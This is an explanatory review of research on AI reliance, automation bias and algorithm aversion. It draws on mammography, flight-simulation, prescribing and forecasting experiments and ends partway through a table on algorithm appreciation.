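# Algorithm Aversion, Automation Bias and AI Reliance: Related Concepts and Why Literature Searches Miss Them

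## What do AI reliance, algorithm aversion and automation bias mean?

People sometimes follow a machine's advice when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. Psychologists, engineers, computer scientists, economists and doctors have studied this behaviour under different names. AI reliance means following the advice of an AI system. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own effort to find and weigh information. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm. The term originally referred to cases where people know that the algorithm outperforms the human alternative.

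For example, a radiologist may look at a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, to decide whether the woman should come back for further tests. AI software analyses the same image and marks any area that it scores as suspicious. The software is a decision aid, which is any system that gives a person advice or a warning for a decision, such as a formula, an alarm or an AI model. Each mark can be right or wrong, and the radiologist can act on it or dismiss it.

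AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment on this situation led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms. In 30% of the cases, the researchers secretly shifted the AI's rating by one category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They used two names for following the wrong rating, depending on whether the AI or the radiologist rated first. When the AI's rating came first, they called it automation bias, and it happened in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When the radiologists rated first and then switched to the AI's wrong rating, they called it anchoring, and it happened in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). The AI's error rate was far higher than in a working clinic, so these percentages do not estimate how often radiologists go wrong in practice.

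### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, such as the radiologist's opinion of the software. Reliance is behaviour that an observer can record, such as whether the radiologist acts on the software's marks. Researchers on AI commonly take this distinction from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people work with automated systems. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They place trust in a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow.

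Circumstances can keep people from relying on a system they trust, or lead them to rely on one they distrust. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. A radiologist with a full list might likewise trust the software but never open the window that shows its marks. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who uses COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge may distrust COMPAS after a bad experience but still base a sentence on it, either because there is no alternative or to hand off some of the responsibility. A radiologist who doubts the software might also rely on it if the hospital required a written reason for every mark dismissed.

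Not everyone defines trust this way. When Lee and See wrote, the most widely used definition was a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes trust an intention. Some authors went further and defined it as behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, still describes trust as accepting vulnerability and reliance as acting on advice. Lee and See object to the broader definitions because workload, self-confidence and other things also change behaviour. If the radiologist accepts more marks only because the day is busy, a researcher who equates trust with behaviour will wrongly record a rise in trust.

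A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, also concludes that measurements of trust do not show whether people rely on a system when they should.

### The four outcomes

Whether reliance is good or bad depends on the advice. The advice can be right or wrong, and the radiologist can follow or reject it, which gives four outcomes.

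| | Radiologist follows the advice | Radiologist rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** (the software marks a cancer) | Appropriate reliance: the woman comes back for tests | Underreliance: the radiologist dismisses the mark and misses the cancer |
| **Advice is wrong** (the software marks healthy tissue) | Overreliance: a healthy woman comes back for tests | Appropriate reliance: the radiologist dismisses the mark |

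Overreliance is following incorrect advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance covers the other two cases, following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

Suppose the software is right on 90 images out of 100 and the radiologist accepts its advice on all 100. By the table, that makes 90 cases of appropriate reliance, ten of overreliance and none of underreliance. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because the radiologist merely complied. They adopt a stricter definition, under which a person has to be able to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Only a series of cases that includes both kinds of advice can show that ability.

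The table also works only if somebody knows the right answer. Tissue samples or several years of follow-up can usually provide it for mammograms. Most conditions visible on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used the pooled judgement of five experienced specialists as their standard. When the advice concerns taste or morals, there may be no right answer. A person can still rely on an AI system in that case, but the terms overreliance and underreliance no longer apply.

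### First answer, advice, final answer

A radiologist whose decision matches the software's advice may have followed the advice or may have reached the same decision alone. To tell these apart, researchers use the judge-advisor system, an experimental design that Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced in 1995 to study advice between people. The person making the decision, called the "judge" (here the radiologist), gives a first answer, receives the advice, and then gives a final answer.

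*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gives an example of a trial from current work on AI. Participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction about the person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to prove they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again.

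With the first answer on record, a researcher can see who moved. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which person and AI disagree as follows. If the first answer was right and the AI wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is overreliance. If the first answer was wrong and the AI right, changing it is correct reliance on the AI, and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance, another name for underreliance. (A scale with several categories, such as BI-RADS, adds a case that this scheme leaves out, in which the two disagree and both are wrong.) When person and AI agree from the start, nothing follows about reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds this restriction into a formal definition. There the level of reliance is

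Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H),

the probability that the decision-maker's action *a* is the AI's recommendation y_AI, given that it differs from the human recommendation y_H.

Researchers use two definitions of overreliance. The looser one counts any final decision that matches wrong advice, while the stricter one counts only cases where the person gave up a right answer to follow that advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the looser definition an approximation because it mixes people who followed the advice with people who already agreed with it.

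Because of this difference, the two nearly equal rates in the Milan experiment may not measure quite the same thing. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they had given no answer of their own in that session, so some of the 65 matches may be mistakes they would have made anyway. The 61 cases in the other group were changes from a correct first reading.

Asking for a first answer makes an experiment less realistic, because in many workplaces the advice is on the screen from the beginning. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by having radiologists assess the same patient with and without AI, at least two weeks apart, so that the unaided reading could serve as the first answer. Most researchers still ask for a first answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequence of steps and four showed the advice together with the task, with some doing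 both.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. For example, a radiologist might stop examining a mammogram after seeing whether the software marked anything. The idea comes from aviation research. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it more loosely, as a tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems.

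Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm. In the original sense, the person prefers a human despite knowing that the algorithm performs better. For example, a radiologist might consult a colleague instead of the software, despite having seen that the software catches more cancers than the colleague does.

Writers usually match automation bias with overreliance and algorithm aversion with underreliance. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, does roughly this, describing automation bias as a tendency to over-rely and algorithmic aversion as the opposite effect. The match is a useful starting point but imperfect, mainly because the table sorts outcomes, while the two concepts describe tendencies in a person.

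A radiologist with automation bias who has stopped looking will still be right whenever the software is right, so the bias can be present in every case but cause harm in only a few. A radiologist can also follow wrong advice after a careful second look. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) recorded why trainee radiologists changed their ratings after seeing AI output. The reasons were spread fairly evenly across three categories: the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, or something else or unclear. Only the second resembles automation bias, but changing a right rating to follow wrong AI output counts as overreliance whatever the reason.

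Wrong advice doesn't always pull people towards error, either. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%, which fits overreliance. On healthy images that the AI had wrongly marked, their specificity, the share they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. Because every reader did the unaided round first, practice may explain part of the improvement, though it can hardly explain the fall. In AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the journal version, the researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false alarms.

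Algorithm aversion and underreliance also overlap only partly. Reluctance to use the software leads to the right outcome when the software is wrong, and a person can give good advice too little weight without disliking algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues studied 227 radiologists and found that they gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, although those predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Their estimates still moved towards the AI's. They might also have given a colleague's opinion too little weight, so a researcher needs to compare the AI with a human alternative to establish aversion in the original sense.

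ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening trial with 54,991 women, comes close to such a comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, radiologists discussed each flagged image and recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist. This looks like underreliance, and perhaps aversion. But the 22% describes only the women the radiologists chose to recall, and the investigators had not yet analysed the follow-up needed to show whether the radiologists dismissed many real cancers among the rest.

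### A construct and its name

A construct is the psychological property or behaviour that a study sets out to measure. Researchers choose what to call it, so the same construct can have different names in different studies. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted X-ray images before and after AI feedback, and the paper calls a changed answer "decision switching". In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, nine radiologists rated breast ultrasound images, saw the AI's assessment and could then revise their ratings. These are the three steps of the judge-advisor system, but the paper calls the procedure an "AI-assisted reader study".

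Different names sometimes mark a real difference. Automation bias and anchoring in the Milan experiment both end in overreliance, but a radiologist who never forms an opinion may be doing something different from one who forms an opinion and gives it up. Because a literature database searches for words, a reader has to check what the researchers measured to find out whether the behaviors differ.

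This makes it harder to learn what the research as a whole has found. In a systematic literature review, researchers fix their question, search terms and selection rules in advance, then try to collect every study that fits. This guards against picking convenient studies, but researchers can only select from what the search finds.

A reader who searches for one name may therefore miss studies published under another. Dratsch and colleagues measured how far 27 radiologists followed right and wrong ratings from a supposed AI system. This is AI reliance by any definition above, but the word "reliance" does not appear in their abstract. Agarwal and colleagues use neither "reliance" nor "aversion" in their abstract and keywords, though they mention the similarity to algorithm aversion in a footnote. Eckhardt and colleagues searched for "reliance" and its compounds, but found 26 of their 71 studies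 only by following references and citations, partly because some did not mention reliance in the title, abstract or keywords.

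## What have experiments on automation bias found?

Research on automation bias began with airline cockpits. By the 1990s, computers on airliners were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and checking for faults, and the aviation industry promoted them as a way to reduce human error. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka suspected that the computers would also lead pilots into new kinds of error, and set out the term "automation bias" in a 1996 book chapter. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation could lead them into error.

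Researchers studying automation bias distinguished two errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. For example, a pilot might overlook falling oil pressure because no warning appeared. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, a pilot might shut down the engine that the computer reports is on fire when the gauges show that the other engine is failing.

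In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley placed such errors in a wider scheme that divides people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions, so it includes automation bias. Disuse is neglect of automation that could help. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who have to run it, and it can encourage both misuse and disuse.

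Parasuraman and Riley blame disuse mostly on false alarms, which are hard to avoid when a problem is rare. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off on 1% of flights without one. Over 1,000 flights, crews will hear about ten false alarms and one real one, and may well start ignoring the alarm. Designers often overlook this when they decide how sensitive to make an alarm.

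### The flight-simulation experiment

To show that an aid causes errors, researchers need to know how many errors people would make without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, therefore compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

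Eighty students each completed eight "flights" of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They had to use a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the map and gauges were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six.

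| | Mean correct responses with the aid | Mean correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(For the events on which the aid was silent, Skitka counted any response as correct, since it showed that the person had noticed. The last unaided figure for wrong instructions follows from the others by subtraction.)

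Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen, and 23% of these students followed all six.

In the 1999 paper, the students with the aid did better over all 100 events, but worse than those without it on the twelve events where the aid failed. The abstract reports that the students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true only of those twelve events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the disparity reported in the abstract should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

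### Why people follow a wrong aid

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for automation bias, which can operate together. One is a mental shortcut. A pilot could check an engine's health by comparing several gauges, but an automated aid condenses the readings into one message that is usually right. Reading the message takes less effort, so the pilot skips the gauges. A pilot who believes the aid is more reliable than their own judgment also sees little reason to check it.

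Another mechanism is shared responsibility. People often put less effort into a task when others share it, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Similarly, a pilot who thinks of the aid as the crew member in charge of the gauges may pay less attention to them and stop noticing problems that the aid doesn't flag.

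Skitka's questionnaire gives some support to these ideas. Students who said the aid made them more accurate tended to commit more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and more commission errors (0.59). So did students who said it let them offload responsibility (0.44 and 0.66). But the students answered after the flights, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than why they did it.

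Blind trust in the aid doesn't explain the results well. On average the students thought that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, yet they still followed it. Those who estimated that it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. Skitka's text concludes the opposite, that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. This seems to misread the sign of the correlation, because the students had estimated how often the aid failed, not how often it worked.

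A person who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and discounted them. Skitka tested this with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario. Each version stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the students' mean score was 0.01. They mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had followed wrong instructions because they never checked the gauges.

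This can't be the whole explanation. Choosing between two sources on paper is easier than flying a plane. Also, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing".

Some commission errors may also have little to do with automation. In the flight task, the wrong instructions called for action, while the gauges usually implied that none was needed, so people who followed the instructions may have been favouring action rather than the computer. Skitka separated these explanations in a scenario in which 61 students decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. When the computer recommended the shutdown and the gauges looked normal, the students leaned towards the computer (a mean of 0.36). When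 the gauges called for the shutdown and the computer reported no problem, they leaned towards the gauges (−0.38). They preferred to act when in doubt, whichever source called for it. A scenario about an overheating car produced a similar preference, but only when the driver could stop in a safe neighbourhood.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system that the user assumes is working. The term comes from research on people who supervise machines, while "automation bias" comes from research on people who receive advice. Romeo and Conti (2025) report in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that researchers disagree about whether the two are distinct. Some distinguish them by the thinking and circumstances that produce them. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that they overlap because both depend on attention.

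Their argument is that people have limited attention and usually several things to do, so when an aid handles one task well, its user shifts attention to the others. If the aid then fails to report a fault, the user misses it too. Researchers who study monitoring would call this complacency, while those who study decision aids would call it an omission error. Limited attention also explains many commission errors, because a user who isn't attending to the gauges won't notice that they contradict the aid. It can also explain why some users look at a gauge without registering what it shows.

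The word "complacency" causes some confusion. Skitka wrote that her flight experiment showed automation bias was not "a general tendency toward complacency". She meant that the students were not careless in general, since those without the aid caught nearly all of the critical events. That finding is compatible with automation complacency as Parasuraman and Manzey use the term, for a lapse caused by the automation itself.

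If attention is the cause, a more reliable aid can make its rare errors harder to catch. Each correct answer encourages users to stop checking. Failures reduce trust, especially the first one, but a highly reliable aid gives users few failures to learn from. Users may also lose skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before routine use to 22.4% after. The study compared only before and after, so other changes over the same period may have contributed.

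A more accurate aid can let fewer errors through even if its user catches a smaller share of them. Suppose one aid is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and its user catches six of the errors, so four get through. If a better aid is wrong in two cases and its user catches neither, only two get through. But if the better aid were wrong in five cases and the user caught none, five would get through, one more than with the less accurate aid.

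### Prescribing, mammography and diagnosis

Medical experiments have found the same errors in people doing work they trained for. Lyell and colleagues asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine fictional patients each, choosing from a list of drugs in simulated hospital software. Every list contained one drug that would harm the patient. For three patients, the software correctly warned about this drug. For another three, it gave no warning about the harmful drug but warned about a safe one. For the remaining three, it made no checks, and the students knew this. The students could look up any drug in a standard reference, and the experimenters told them to double-check the warnings because these were occasionally wrong.

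| Software | Cases in which the student missed the harmful drug | Cases in which the student left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct warnings | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect warnings | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Missing the harmful drug is an omission error, and leaving out the safe drug is a commission error. With incorrect warnings, students made far more of both errors than they did without software. Lyell and colleagues also expected longer drug lists and interruptions to increase errors, since both use up attention, but neither had a clear effect, which doesn't fit well with explanations based on workload.

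Two features of the design may have inflated the omission errors. Whenever the software missed the harmful drug, it also warned about a safe one, so some students may have thought they'd found the problem and stopped looking. The experiment cannot separate this from the effect of a missing warning alone. For the patients without checks, the experimenters advised the students to use the reference work to find errors, which may have made them unusually careful. Some students may have made commission errors as a precaution, leaving out the safe drug because a missing drug can seem less dangerous than a harmful one.

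Dratsch and colleagues found the same problem in qualified specialists. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, though accuracy fell least among the most experienced.

The radiologist study compared accuracy with wrong suggestions to accuracy with right ones, which exaggerates the harm because the gap also includes any help from the right suggestions. In the prescribing experiment, students missed the harmful drug in 8.3% of cases with correct warnings, 49.1% with no software, and 77.8% with incorrect warnings. Of the almost 70-point gap between correct and incorrect warnings, about 41 points are therefore help from correct warnings, and only about 29 are harm from incorrect ones.

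Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, give a different kind of advice because they can propose a diagnosis and argue for it in fluent prose. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites a randomised trial from 2025 in which physicians showed significant automation bias when such a model gave them wrong advice. The advice misled them even though, according to Sánchez, they had received training in AI literacy. Sánchez treats the evidence of harm from AI advice as a signal that needs confirmation, because it comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

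Physicians don't automatically accept a language model's answers, either. In another randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access to it would have scored much higher if they had adopted all its answers.

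### Do unmotivated participants explain the effect?

Many experiments on AI advice use crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks. They earn more by working fast, and a wrong answer about a fictional defendant or patient has little consequence for them. Accepting the AI's answer may be a sensible way to finish quickly, in which case the results would reflect the incentives of crowdwork more than how people respond to automation.

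Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in. Two others recruited people with expertise but gave them tasks unlike their own work. Three studies gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts and realistic tasks.

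The pattern is suggestive, but the list of nine studies includes one twice, and the breakdown adds up to ten. The studies also differ in several ways at once. Most of those that found the bias asked people to predict something uncertain, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and such predictions are harder to check than a mark on an image. With so few studies, nobody can tell whether motivation, expertise or the type of task made the difference. A small study of experts may also miss a real effect.

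Low motivation cannot explain the medical results, because radiologists, physicians and senior medical students all followed wrong advice on tasks from their own profession. Skitka's 80 students took part for course credit and may not have cared much about a simulated flight, but she reports that automation bias also appeared in two-person crews of pilots in a NASA simulator. The students without the aid were also just as unmotivated as those with it, but they caught 97% of the events that the aid failed to announce. Poor motivation probably makes the effect larger in crowdwork experiments, so their error rates are a bad guide to error rates in hospitals.

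### Is following a reliable aid a bias?

In the flight experiment, the aid was right on 88 of 100 events, and the students who had it scored higher overall. They might reasonably argue that trusting it was a good policy, and that their errors on the other twelve events resulted from that policy rather than from faulty thinking.

By a rough estimate from the means in Skitka's report, the aid added about 0.13 correct responses per event when it was right and removed about 0.52 when it was silent or wrong. If people kept behaving in the same way, the aid would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about one event in five. The same calculation for the prescribing experiment, counting both kinds of error equally, gives a threshold of about one case in three. The software in that experiment failed on half of the patients for whom it was active, far more often than the students had reason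 to expect.

Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Some of them may have relied on the AI too readily, but patients were still better off in terms of cancer detection.

A policy can be better than no aid and still be worse than using the aid with more care. Whether a person should check a piece of advice depends on the probability *p* that it is wrong, the loss *L* from following wrong advice and the cost *c* of checking. If a check always reveals the error, it is worth making when

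*pL > c*.

In the flight experiment, about 6% of the aid's instructions were wrong, so checking a gauge was worthwhile if a mistake was more than about 17 times as bad as the effort of checking. A mistake during a real engine fire would obviously be that bad, but it is hard to say whether one was for a student earning course credit, because the experimenters attached no penalty to errors.

The students seem to have gained little by not checking the gauges, which is some evidence that they weren't making a sensible trade. If they had skipped the gauges to concentrate on flying, their tracking should have improved, but it was no better than that of the students without the aid. They also found the task just as difficult and reported just as much effort. The written scenarios, however, suggest that people weigh a machine's advice against other evidence quite sensibly once they have both in front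 of them.

The word "bias" therefore describes failing to check advice better than it describes following it. A study that records only final answers cannot distinguish someone who skipped a worthwhile check from someone who reasonably followed advice that turned out to be wrong. To tell them apart, researchers also need to record what people looked at and set penalties for errors and for checking.

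### What reduces the errors?

Obvious remedies have often failed. Skitka tested several in a second flight experiment with 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. A second crew member made no difference to omission or commission errors. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions, or telling students during training that they must check the instructions. Only teaching students about both kinds of error and how to avoid them helped. These students made an average of 2.6 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.8 after the usual training, but their omission errors did not fall.

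In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) found something similar with AI that recommends job applicants. Participants who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those reminded of their responsibility for the decision did not. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though this is a correlation, and careful people may do both. The evidence on responsibility is mixed, because an earlier flight-simulation experiment found that responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced errors.

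Seeing an aid fail may reduce overreliance more than a warning does. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments on industrial process control in which participants saw the aid make mistakes during training and relied on it less afterwards. But people might also start to reject good advice, so researchers need to measure both kinds of error.

Romeo and Conti conclude that explaining an AI's advice makes the AI more acceptable to users but is often not enough to make their decisions more accurate. An explanation that is too technical or too simple can even increase misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Getting people to put more effort into checking the advice is more promising. This is easier when a check is quick, as when a radiologist looks again at the spot the software marked. A judge has no quick way to verify a prediction about the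 next two years.

Another possibility is to withhold the advice until the person has formed an opinion. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied on AI more when they saw its recommendation first. In the Milan experiment on mammograms, however, radiologists ended up with the AI's wrong rating about as often whether they saw it before or after making their own.

Most of these remedies target commission errors, where the person has advice to question. A "Verify" prompt appears only with an instruction, and an explanation only with a recommendation, so neither helps with omission errors, where the aid has reported nothing. To catch what the aid has missed, people have to keep checking for themselves every case in which it reports nothing, which is the work they usually expect it to do for them.

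## What have experiments on algorithm aversion found?

Research on algorithm aversion grew out of an older dispute over whether experts or formulas make better predictions. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert studies a case and forms a judgment, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts of the case in a fixed way. A simple formula might multiply each of a student's test scores by a weight and add the results. Meehl reviewed 20 studies of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas outperformed the experts.

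Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite later work by Robyn Dawes in which simple formulas also beat experts at clinical diagnosis and at forecasting the success of graduate students. They also cite a meta-analysis from 2000 that pooled the results of 136 studies on human health and behaviour. The formulas were 10% more accurate than the experts on average, and they did better far more often than they did worse.

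Many experts did not believe the findings. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace the first report of this resistance to Meehl's book. In 1979, Dawes discussed possible reasons for it. People may want perfect forecasts, believe that formulas cannot learn, find them dehumanising, or doubt that using them for important decisions is ethical.

For decades, the evidence that people resisted algorithms consisted mostly of anecdotes and low rates of use. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a 2009 survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms for clinical predictions. But low use doesn't prove aversion, because a psychologist may have no suitable formula or may never have heard of one. Early experiments had conflicting results. In one that Logg and colleagues describe, people who imagined being patients were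 more likely to follow a recommendation to have an operation if it came from a doctor rather than a computer. In another, people solving logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from a computer.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory played the role of business school admissions officers. They read real applications, which included details such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each student had gone on to do. Predictions were percentiles, so 80 meant that the participant expected the student to have done better than 80% of classmates. Participants knew that a statistical model also predicted each student's performance from the same information.

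The experimenters randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups first went through 15 practice cases and learned the right answer after each one, but each group saw different forecasts. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, and the choice applied to all ten. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. At the end, they rated their confidence in their own forecasts and in the model's from 1 to 5.

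| Group | Forecasts seen in practice | Mean confidence in the model | Mean confidence in own forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Human | Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Model | The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Model and human | Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it. The share choosing the model was about 40 percentage points lower among those who had seen both forecasters than among those who hadn't seen the model perform, according to an estimate from the published test statistics.

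Other versions of the experiment had the same result. In two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and the gap was smaller, at roughly 15 points in each. In another laboratory study, 354 people chose between the model and a previous participant, rather than between the model and themselves, and the gap was a little under 25 points. *Replication report resources*, a guide to repeating the experiments, says that Jung and Seiter replicated the larger airline study in 2021 and found an effect of similar size.

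Choosing the human was a mistake for anyone trying to earn money. People's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the business-school task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters perform in practice, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even those who saw the model do better chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study that difference could be due to chance.

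Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people forgive mistakes by humans more readily than mistakes by algorithms. Seeing the model perform reduced participants' confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, but only one study clearly showed the same effect for seeing a human perform. According to an older theory, people reject algorithms because they believe only a human can be perfect. The larger airline study is evidence against this, because participants in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction.

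Inflated expectations may explain part of the result. In that study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and themselves about 17. The model actually got six right, and participants got two. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts expected it to get 15 right, and those who had seen only their own expected to get eight right themselves. Both estimates were about half those of the first group, so by this measure people did not judge the algorithm more harshly than themselves. The case for a double standard depends on participants' choices and on their confidence ratings, which fell for the model but barely changed for themselves.

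### Letting people adjust the forecast

In the 2015 experiments, people who chose the model had to accept all of its forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues later tested whether people would use a model more if they could change its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict the percentiles of 20 high-school students on a maths test and told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

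When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. That share rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and to 73% when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Participants who could make changes also forecast more accurately on average, because more of them used the model.

In a second experiment, with 816 people online, even a very small amount of control made people more likely to choose the model. Only 47% chose it when they couldn't adjust it, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by up to ten percentiles, 71% with a limit of five and 68% with a limit of two. People who chose an adjustable model used only about half of the adjustment allowed. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use an algorithm again.

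People's preference for forecasts they can modify may have little to do with algorithms. In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. They may dislike committing to any forecaster they expect to be wrong sometimes. An all-or-nothing choice may therefore make people look more averse to algorithms than they would be at work, where they can usually accept some of a system's advice and change the rest. In the first experiment, another group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by an average of 8 percentiles, compared with 19 for people who didn't see the model's forecasts.

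### Algorithm appreciation

Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite effect, which they named algorithm appreciation. People gave more weight to advice when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told it came from a person. The researchers used the judge-advisor system, in which people give a first answer, receive advice, and then give a final answer. Everyone doing a task received the same advice, and only the description of its source differed. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely).

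| Task | Participants | Mean weight, advice "from an algorithm" | Mean weight, advice "from people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
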